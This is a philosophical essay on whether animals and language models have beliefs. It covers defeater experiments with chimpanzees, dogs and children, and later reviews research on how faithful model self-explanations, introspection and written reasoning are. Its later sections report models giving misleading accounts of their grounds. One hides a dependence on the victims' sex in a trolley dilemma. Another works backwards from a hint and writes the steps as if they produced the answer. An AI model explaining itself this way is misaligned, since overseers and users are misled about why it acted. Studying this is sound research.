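In a second study, 17 apes saw a partner choose the box that the apes themselves believed was empty. When the apes had no information of their own, they followed their partner 63% of the time, but a partner's disagreement did not make them check more. Even three-year-old children checked more in this situation. Melis and Monsó accept that the lens study involved two conflicting pieces of evidence, which an animal can weigh without thinking about evidence. They say only that the result points toward reflection.

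### Whether the animals learned something simpler

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, like the general idea but think that none of these studies supports it. Their main example is an experiment with dogs. A person pointed to the container with food in it, then sometimes to an empty one, then again to the one with food. In the last phase the dogs tended not to follow her pointing, but they did follow a stranger's. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs judged the first person to be unreliable. Niederl and Virányi reply that repeatedly following her pointing and finding nothing could have weakened the dogs' association between her pointing and food. The dogs had no such experience with the stranger.

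They call the general difficulty the *Acquisition Problem*. An animal that learns from being misled that a source is unreliable has also had the chance to learn a simple rule about whom or what to avoid. The chimpanzees in the lens study might have learned to avoid the grape that looked bigger in a box, because it always turned out to be the small one. But they still had to pass up what looked like the bigger grape, which chimpanzees usually find very hard, so the lens study seems to favor Melis and Monsó somewhat more than the pointing study does.

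Niederl and Virányi propose an experiment in which an animal can take food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. The opaque tunnel is better only if a competitor is watching. If the animal learns about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, and then chooses the opaque tunnel the first time it encounters all three together, an association learned in training doesn't explain its choice.

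A later study tested how chimpanzees respond to defeaters. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) report that chimpanzees kept their first choice of hiding place when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. In another experiment in the series, described in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the chimpanzees changed their choice more readily after a new clue, such as a second piece of food dropping into a box, than after the experimenter just shook the same box again.

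*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes the experiment on defeaters, which tested 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the comparison trials the screen was transparent, so the chimpanzee still had reason to think the food was there. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a location after hearing something rattle there, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The chimpanzees switched locations significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing the transparent screen or the leaf, and the effect was about the same for sight and sound.

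Niederl and Virányi object that this evidence overrides the earlier evidence instead of undermining it. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a box is four times as likely to rattle with an apple in it as without one. After a rattle, the chance that the apple is in that box is 80%. If the stone shows only that the rattle was worthless as evidence, the chance falls back to 50%. If it shows that the box contains a stone and no apple, the chance falls to zero, and the chimpanzee should switch to the other box, which it can do without thinking about its evidence.

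The leaf makes this objection less convincing. A chimpanzee that switched only because it had seen something other than the hidden food should have switched after the leaf too. These chimpanzees seem to have grasped that the stone explained the noise. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says it is very hard to explain their behavior without some notion of reflection. But a chimpanzee could think "it was a stone that rattled" and give up the apple without thinking about evidence, since that thought is about a stone and a noise. The hiker could likewise think only about where the prankster put the sign. An animal may be able to respond to many undermining defeaters by keeping track of what caused what.

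In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children, using the kind of test that Melis and Monsó had sketched. One person always indicated the screen with a reward behind it, and another was right only half the time. Each indicated the screen first by crouching, then by lifting something, then with a sound, so a subject who distrusted the unreliable person could show it as soon as she switched to a new signal. None of the three groups did. In later tasks that set the two people against each other, the subjects preferred the reliable one in 49.78% of trials. All three groups followed both people less as the experiment went on. They may have concluded that the pair was unreliable, or they may just have become unsure what to do. Adults, by contrast, respond selectively to unreliable sources, depending on the strength of the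 counterevidence, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

These children were about two and a half, and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. Failing one complicated task doesn't prove that they can't respond to undermining defeaters, but even if better tests confirmed that they can't, we would still say they have beliefs. The dispute over chimpanzees is therefore about whether some animals meet a nonverbal version of the grounds condition, not the responsiveness condition, which requires only what the gazelle does.

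### Two objections to demanding reflection

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that a long line of philosophers, including Davidson, over-intellectualize the mind. They hold that a creature can represent the world only if it can also represent the conditions that make this possible, such as the difference between how things seem and how they are. A toddler who sees a ball roll under the sofa would then need some grasp of appearance or evidence before she could believe the ball is there. These ideas are much harder than the idea of a ball. Burge argues that the science of perception explains how she comes to represent the ball without assuming she has any such ideas. He adds that she can be *entitled* to her belief, meaning that it has good support that she doesn't need to understand.

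A defender of reflection could answer that the science explains how the toddler perceives the ball, and that Burge assumes she also believes something about it. But she will go behind the sofa to get the ball, and look elsewhere if it isn't there. It is hard to see why she would also need a concept of evidence to have a belief about where it is.

The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith denies that reflection has special authority. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that examining a belief is another ordinary psychological process, which may be more or less reliable than the one that produced the belief. The company director who prefers Tim to Arya because of a bias can examine her opinion carefully, but if the bias also influences which reasons occur to her, she will end up more confident and no more accurate. Kornblith adds that if a belief is unacceptable until we have reflected on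 it, we must also reflect on the thoughts we have while reflecting, and so on without end.

This regress counts against requiring people to actually reflect. It counts less against requiring only that they be able to, because nobody has to use an ability endlessly. The point about authority applies to both requirements. If reflection is one more fallible process, it is unclear why merely being able to reflect should make the difference between having beliefs and having none. Reflection is still useful, since the director's second look might have caught a mistake. Melis and Blakey likewise note that one can accept unreflective responses to evidence without thinking less of reflection in adults.

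### Beliefs that nobody could revise

Even the weaker condition may be too strong, since people cling to some convictions whatever the evidence. Helton accepts this but thinks that a believer must still be *able* to revise a belief. Helton's argument combines a rule about how we ought to think with the principle that we are obliged to do only what we can.

1. Anyone who believes *p* and has strong enough evidence against *p*, with nothing to discredit that evidence, ought rationally to revise the belief.
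2. Anyone who ought rationally to revise a state can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So anyone who believes *p* and has such evidence can revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

The ability to revise a belief need not be under the believer's voluntary control. People can fall asleep and recognize their friends' voices, though they can't do either by deciding to. The ability depends on a person's mechanisms and skills, not on her other attitudes. A juror who dislikes a defendant too much to see his innocence still counts as able to revise her opinion, because she would do so if she lost the dislike. Helton can therefore count most stubborn opinions as beliefs, including that of someone too fond of a friend to accept that the friend is a thief.

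Sheryl is a harder case. She believes, on excellent evidence, that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers for the market's move to Sundays, her friends tell her about it, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday. But she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays, and must be supposing it, pretending it or merely entertaining the thought.

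Most people would probably say she believes it, because she says so sincerely, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Helton replies that none of these guarantees belief. A self-deceived man may sincerely say that his husband is faithful while believing otherwise, someone pretending to be an elephant acts like one, and a student can draw conclusions from the supposition that a triangle has four sides. Even all three together may not be enough. In the novel *Uncle Vampire*, a teenager, Carolyn, sincerely says that her uncle is a vampire, and the idea guides much of what she does and thinks. He has in fact been molesting her. Helton thinks it more natural to call this a far-reaching pretense than a belief.

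But Carolyn's case depends on her knowing what her uncle really does, whereas Sheryl has no second view of the market that she is avoiding. Suppose Sheryl's lesion occurs on a Tuesday, before the market moves. On Wednesday she says, plans and expects exactly what she did on Monday. It would be strange if she had stopped believing overnight that the market was on Fridays.

We could also resist premise 1. Helton considers a similar argument, which starts from the rule that we ought to form beliefs on good evidence. Some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever crosses their minds. If so, that argument might imply that people have no beliefs, and Helton therefore rejects the rule, despite its appeal. We could likewise reject premise 1 because it implies that Sheryl has no belief about the market, or we could limit it to beliefs that the person is able to revise. The limited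 rule would still explain why someone who sees an empty fruit bowl ought to change her mind.

### Delusions

Sheryl is fictional, but some patients seem to be in a similar position. A person with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, usually his wife. He maintains this even when she answers questions that only his wife could answer, and may say that the impostor has been well briefed. Flores (2021) explains in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* that philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. Some assume that delusions are beliefs and infer that beliefs need not respond to evidence. Others assume that beliefs must respond to evidence and infer that delusions are something else, such as imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs.

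Flores argues that, contrary to what both sides assume, patients have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence about their delusion, but powerful factors *mask* it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Frightening experiences that seem to confirm the delusion might be one such mask. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some delusions are impossible to refute in practice, so patients who keep them may not be ignoring any decisive evidence.

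We could explain any stubborn state by saying that something masks its responsiveness to evidence, so this reply needs independent signs that the capacity exists. Some patients show such signs. In 1979 the neurologists Michael Alexander and Frank Benson and the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss described a man who, after a head injury, insisted that an almost identical family had replaced his own. When they asked what he would think if somebody else told him such a story, he said he would find it extremely hard to believe. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he recognized the force of the evidence but did not react to it.

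This suggests a version of the condition that is weaker than Helton's. A believer must recognize evidence for and against *p* in an orderly way, and her view must change with it unless something in particular prevents this. The man with two families meets it. Sheryl probably does too, if the flyers at least puzzle her. If she found nothing odd in a market full of stalls on a Sunday, it would be less clear that she had a view about market days and not just a habit of going out on Fridays. (Whether language models revise their answers in an orderly way is a question for experiments.)

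### Views that keep two states

Some patients with Capgras delusion say an impostor has replaced their wife, but never report her missing and live more or less calmly with the supposed impostor. Their behavior suggests a different belief from the one they state. Marley-Payne describes philosophers who would settle such conflicts by what a person says, and replies that verbal and nonverbal states are equally good candidates for belief. We may therefore do better to recognize two states than to argue over which one is the belief.

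Dennett distinguishes beliefs from opinions in "How to Change Your Mind" (1978), where an opinion is something like a bet on the truth of a sentence. A woman might weigh the arguments about whether flying is safe, decide that it is, and say so whenever the subject comes up, but still grip the armrest in flight, which shows that her belief hasn't changed. Changing one's mind, in the sense of reaching a new verdict, means changing an opinion, whereas beliefs shift by themselves as information comes in. Dennett would grant the dog beliefs but no opinions. He would grant the classifier at most the poor kind of belief a thermostat has, and no opinions, since producing the word "malignant" is not the same as betting on a sentence that one understands.

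L. Jonathan Cohen drew the line differently in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe *p*, in his view, is to be disposed to feel that *p* is true when one considers the matter. To *accept* *p* is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think. We can choose our policies but not our feelings, so a lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent without feeling that he is. The senior dermatologist's diagnosis is a belief in Cohen's sense even if she has no idea what prompted the feeling. Cohen thought that animals and infants have beliefs but don't accept anything. By his definitions, a classifier without feelings has no beliefs, and it accepts nothing because it adopts no policies.

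The philosopher Keith Frankish connects the two states in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). First-level beliefs come in degrees, form without our attention and guide most of what we do. Second-level beliefs are conscious and all-or-nothing, and they are policies of treating something as a premise in conscious reasoning. People carry out these policies because of what they believe and want at the first level. Once the young doctor decides that the mole is malignant, she plans on that basis partly because she believes, at the first level, that she has committed herself to this premise and wants to stick to it. The dog would have only first-level beliefs. The classifier would have no second-level beliefs, and it is doubtful that its number is a first-level belief, since the classifier wants nothing that the number could help it to get.

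Peter Carruthers also thinks that people share one form of cognition with animals and have a second that depends on language. According to a review of essays on animal minds in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doubts that the second does the real thinking, and calls its products "faux thoughts". But on any of these views, the second state is the one most closely tied to reasons. If someone has decided to treat a claim as true, it makes sense to ask why, and she can usually say. The grounds condition is therefore much more plausible for opinion and acceptance than for belief in general. If "belief" covers both states, as Marcus's several senses of the word would allow, the dog can have beliefs without meeting the grounds condition.

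Dennett and Frankish both say that a creature with ordinary beliefs acquires the second state when it learns to use language. A language model would be an odd case for them, because it might be able to state and defend a verdict without any of the beliefs that support a person's opinions.

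## What language models can report about the grounds of their answers

A language model that calls a mole malignant can also explain its answer, which the image classifier cannot do. To judge whether the explanation gives the model's grounds, we need to know how the model produces it.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It breaks the text it receives into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A series of layers changes these numbers, and the network uses the result to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If a doctor describes a mole and asks for a diagnosis, this procedure produces the word "malignant". If she then asks why, the same procedure produces the explanation, continuing a text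 that now includes the first answer.

A language model's explanation of its diagnosis is a second output, which may or may not depend on whatever produced the first. The model can draw on the activations it computed for the earlier text, so the feature that led to the diagnosis could also shape the explanation. But the model has also learned from many texts in which people explain diagnoses, so it could give the same explanation, such as an irregular border, simply because people often do.

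Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation of its answer does not match how it computed the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit in parallel, then combining the two results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

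The shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings also gave the kind of reason people usually have. But the addition example is less damaging than it looks. Carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95, so the model gave a good justification. It misdescribed its method, but most people couldn't say how their brains come up with 15 when they add 6 and 9. The mistake is about a cause rather than a ground, so we learn more from cases in which a model has to say which considerations made a difference.

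Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches how the model decides, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' explanations are highly plausible but may not be faithful. One reason it gives is that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about that process. That reason is not enough, because a person's explanations come from the same brain as her decisions, and some of them are accurate. Faithfulness depends on whether the information that settled the answer also shapes the explanation, which experiments can test.

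### Predicting a model from its explanations

If a bank clerk says she turned down a loan because of the applicant's debts, we expect her to approve a similar applicant who has none. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025.

A model answered a question about a short description, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then took another description from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer for this second description, once knowing only its first answer and once after also reading its explanation. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, on topics including medical diagnoses, people's incomes, employees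 who might quit and moral dilemmas.

If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions more accurate. But when the predictions are already good, there is little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of what was possible. They call this the *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

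Predictions of GPT-5.2's behavior were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. That is an improvement of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, or a gain of about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

The gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for one of the Gemma 3 models. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from the Gemma 3 models made the predictions worse. Some of the predictors' errors were unavoidable, however good the explanations, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For one Qwen 3 model, even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%, compared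 with the 36% that its explanations provided.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its choice apparently depended on the victims' sex, which its explanation didn't mention.

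An explanation can help people or models predict a model's answers without coming from self-knowledge. Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often, and reading one roughly halved this error. Almost any sensible explanation might do that, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For the Claude models, it was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models.

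Most of the benefit therefore came from things another capable model could have written, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought a stranger could have given most people's explanations. The remaining advantage was small but appeared in all five model families. Some models might have gained it by looking back at reasoning they had written before answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models wrote no such reasoning and had an advantage too.

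Prediction doesn't settle whether a model's report about itself is true *because* of what it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for such networks, because its training taught it to say so. The model didn't arrive at that description by examining its own design. To settle the question, we need to look at what causes the report.

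### Choosing well before reporting well

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. For each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on examples of the characters' choices but never showed them the weights.

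The models learned to choose much as the characters would. The researchers then asked them, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights that best explained the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the same models answered without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

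Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model whose inner workings are open to inspection. At one stage of training, the correlation between its choices and the preferences it was learning was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. At a later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Nobody had trained the model to report anything, and it made its reports in fresh conversations, so it couldn't work out its preferences by looking back at its choices.

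Before this training, the model's reports were moderately accurate, probably because both its choices and its reports followed common sense. The training gave it arbitrary preferences, and for a while its reports failed to reflect them. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not recover in the same way.

Atkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether the accurate reports had the same cause as the choices. They had trained the model by adding small sets of new weights, called *adapters*, to its 64 layers. Removing the adapters a few layers at a time showed that the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the model at the later stage than at the early one. They suspect that the model already had a mechanism for putting information into words, which could use the preferences only if they were stored in early enough layers.

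They tested this idea on a smaller model with 40 layers, which had learned to choose well but reported badly. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to be the opposite of them.

For a more direct test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of smaller adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. They built one adapter in each pair on the early stage of the large model and the other on the later stage. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the later stage gave accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports.

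| | Built on the early stage | Built on the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Most important layer for choices | 49 | 38 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |
| Average similarity between the parts used for choices and for reports (1 = same pattern) | 0.08 | 0.34 |

These figures are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened on the adapters. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task survived. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to preserve the same share of the effect.

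This is good evidence that choices and accurate reports partly share a cause. But a similarity of 0.34 is far from complete, and the scores of the two groups overlap, so we cannot use the method to decide whether to trust a particular model. Some models with accurate reports had low scores, and the researchers suggest that these models might report accurately without drawing on what drives their choices. They also repeated part of the study with Gemma 4, a newer family. A Gemma model that reported accurately also stored its preferences in early layers, but its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

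### Beliefs, or access to them?

The two stages of Qwen3-32B are a useful test of the five-step argument because the model's choices changed much less than its reports did. Suppose one of the characters, Gregor Samsa, cares mostly about noise when he buys a washing machine. The preference is Samsa's, but the model might believe that he would like a particular machine, on the ground that it is quiet. Did the later stage gain beliefs like this one, or only access to them?

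If believing something requires being able to report one's grounds, the model had no such belief at the early stage and had met at least this requirement by the later stage. This is a strange conclusion, because the model was already choosing the right machines at the early stage. Suppose a man always buys the quietest appliance but insists that he goes by price, until he notices what he has been doing. He has learned something about himself, but he already believed that the quiet appliances were better. The comparison suggests that if the model had no beliefs at the early stage, its poor reports are not the reason, though it does not prove that the model had beliefs then.

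Atkinson and colleagues also found that when the model could write out some reasoning first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, without the sharp early drop seen in the main experiment, where it had to state the weights immediately. This was a single run, and they do not say how the reasoning helped, though it may have let the model try out a few imaginary choices. The model's failure to report the weights depended partly on how they asked, and it would be odd if its having any beliefs about Samsa depended on that too.

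A defender of the argument could reply that believing requires being able to *consider* reasons, whether or not one can report the original grounds. The experiment provides little evidence about this ability. Giving noise a weight of −80 is not the same as considering whether noise matters, and the experiment did not test whether the model would change its answer if told that Samsa had gone deaf.

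A better reason to think the later stage came closer to belief is that the preferences could by that stage influence both choices and reports. At the early stage, they seem to have been stored where they could influence choices but not reports. Stich thought that a belief can serve as a premise in reasoning about almost anything, and information that several processes can use is closer to this than information that only one can use. Better reports would then be a sign of wider use, not what makes something a belief. We could test for wider use by asking the model to write Samsa's complaint about a new washing machine and checking whether it complains about the noise, but Atkinson and colleagues looked only at choices and reports.

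Research on Claude also suggests that a model can report some of its internal states but not others. In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues found a set of reportable states in a band of middle layers. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache, comments on that report.

### Noticing a planted concept

In October 2025, Lindsey, of Anthropic, published another way to check a model's reports against a known fact about its inner workings. He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

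The models detected the concept before writing the word, so they could not have inferred it from their own output. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the reply denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

Another of his experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were Claude Opus 4.1's own reply, though it made no sense there. The model then described the word as an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. So whether the model treated a word as its own depended partly on its earlier internal state. The ownership condition requires something similar for views, although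 recognizing a claim as one's own view of what is true requires much more than disowning a stray word.

Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment with models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports some evidence of introspection, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, Llama-70B was 75.2% accurate at detecting injections without any background information, but only 37.9% accurate after reading a document that presented introspection as possible. Such information made Qwen-32B more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports evidence that detecting a concept and naming it rely on separate mechanisms, so a model may detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

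In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) obtained more negative results. He altered the computations of eight models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than guessing. Yet a simple statistical classifier applied to the activations detected whether he had made a change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to report such changes was right in all 200 test cases. The models without this training contained the information but did not report it, much like Qwen3-32B at the early stage.

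These experiments concern a model's access to its states more than its access to its grounds. The concept of dust is not a reason for anything the model has concluded. Noticing that concept is like noticing a tune running through one's head, which a person could do without being able to say why she believes anything.

### Unreliable reports and the effects of training

Some reports depend more on how a situation is worded than on the facts. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave an impossible task to four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could use a tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium but did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although they were no closer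 to succeeding. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect.

Szeider concludes that such ratings are poor evidence of how a task is going. He allows that the description itself might have changed an internal state, just as a sugar pill can make a patient feel better, and that the ratings might accurately reflect that state. His result therefore does not show that the reports were false, and it concerns reports of states, not reasons.

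Training can make models' reports about their reasons more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the characters and then asked about the other half. The correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The models also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

A model trained on explanations may only learn to repeat what it has seen. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A", and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The training examples described how the model behaved before this training. Its behavior changed somewhat during training, so some of the descriptions became inaccurate. On new questions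 where its old and current behavior called for different explanations, the model described its current behavior 79% of the time. If it had only learned to imitate the examples, it should have kept describing its old behavior.

This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original ones. With that training, changes to the activations that shifted an answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without it, the correlation was 0.53. Like the study by Atkinson and colleagues, this result suggests that an explanation can draw on the same computations as the answer.

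A model can also detect what influenced its answer and still leave it out of its explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wanted to help. If the story says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model may answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) learned from examples to predict which insertions like this changed their answers, but still tended not to mention them in their explanations. The explanations improved only when the researchers rewarded the models for mentioning insertions that had changed the answer and omitting those that hadn't.

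"Access" to one's grounds can mean at least two things, even when it is only about reporting. A model may correctly say, when asked, whether a particular word influenced it, yet not mention the word when asked why it gave its answer. Similarly, a juror may admit, if asked, that the defendant's accent put her off, but talk only about the evidence when she explains her vote.

### Reasoning written before the answer

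Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can help produce the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from the text it has already written. But the reasoning may not show the model's grounds. The answer may already be settled when the reasoning begins, or the reasoning may leave out what settled it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined models' activations just before they began to write their reasoning. On most tasks, a simple classifier could already predict the final answer well from these activations. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different answer, the model often gave it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similar method to study models' decisions about whether to use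 a software tool. Their interventions reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, as people in the card-trick experiment justified a choice they had not made.

Reasoning can be useful even when the answer can be predicted early. An accountant may suspect at first glance that a total is wrong and then check the figures. If she would have changed her mind had they added up, the check is one of her grounds, even though we could have predicted her verdict from her first impression. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title.

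In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the role of written reasoning depends on the question. They studied two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recalling facts, the researchers could read the final answer from the model's activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the model once its answer seemed settled cut the text by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. On difficult science questions, stopping early cut the text by only about 30%, and the answer usually became clear more gradually as the reasoning progressed.

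When a model wrote that it had made a mistake or suddenly seen the solution, its internal leaning usually changed considerably at some point in the same response. These remarks were therefore more than performance, although they did not consistently appear when the change happened. The written steps are much more plausible as grounds for the answer on hard questions than on easy ones, where the model seemed to have the answer before writing them.

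Even when a model's answer is not settled before it writes out its steps, the steps may hide what determines the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there, but wrote them out as if the answer had followed from them. If the hint had suggested a different number, the model would probably have written different steps.

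## Whether language models have beliefs or only produce outputs

A language model that misreports how it reached an answer may still believe the answer, like the company director who preferred Tim to Arya. We therefore have to look at more than a model's explanations to find out whether it believes anything.

### Predicting words and tracking facts

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, identify a *redescription fallacy* in the argument that a language model only produces outputs, since it learned to predict the next token and so must do nothing else. The argument treats a system's training task as a complete description of what it does. It also ignores the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, in which engineers use people's rankings of its answers to make it more helpful and honest.

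Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare training with evolution. Evolution favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track facts because this helps it predict text.

At least one language model seems to represent the state of a board game internally. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a small model that learned Othello from nothing but lists of moves. Researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program whose only input is the network's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The network also played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training data, so it had not just memorized games.

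Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the conditions set by the main theories of representation. For example, the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and exist because training selected for them. Searle would object that none of this involves consciousness. But anyone who accepts one of these theories has good reason to think that the models' states have content of their own.

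Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have them. They take coding agents, which are language models that plan, write and test software over many steps, as striking new evidence that they do. It seems natural to say that an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But they also note that users set the agent's goals, that each session starts with no memory of the last, and that the agent's behavior comes from a patchwork of training and instructions. The point about goals seems weak, because an employee whose boss sets all her tasks still has beliefs about how to do them, but the other two points are more serious.

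### Looking for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a state with which a model marks a sentence as true or false and which it then uses in deciding what to write. They propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, all of which it can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it mostly marks sentences correctly on subjects that the model should know about.
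- *Coherence*: its verdicts are consistent and survive rephrasing. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truths about cities, numbers and people.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing text, so that changing the state from "true" to "false" changes the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any model meets these criteria, and a test of only one criterion can easily mislead. A probe developed by other researchers was over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe was apparently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

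Later work on larger models has had better results. As Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, researchers found states in these models that separate true from false statements on several subjects, and could change how a model treated a statement by altering those states. But Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether the models have beliefs.

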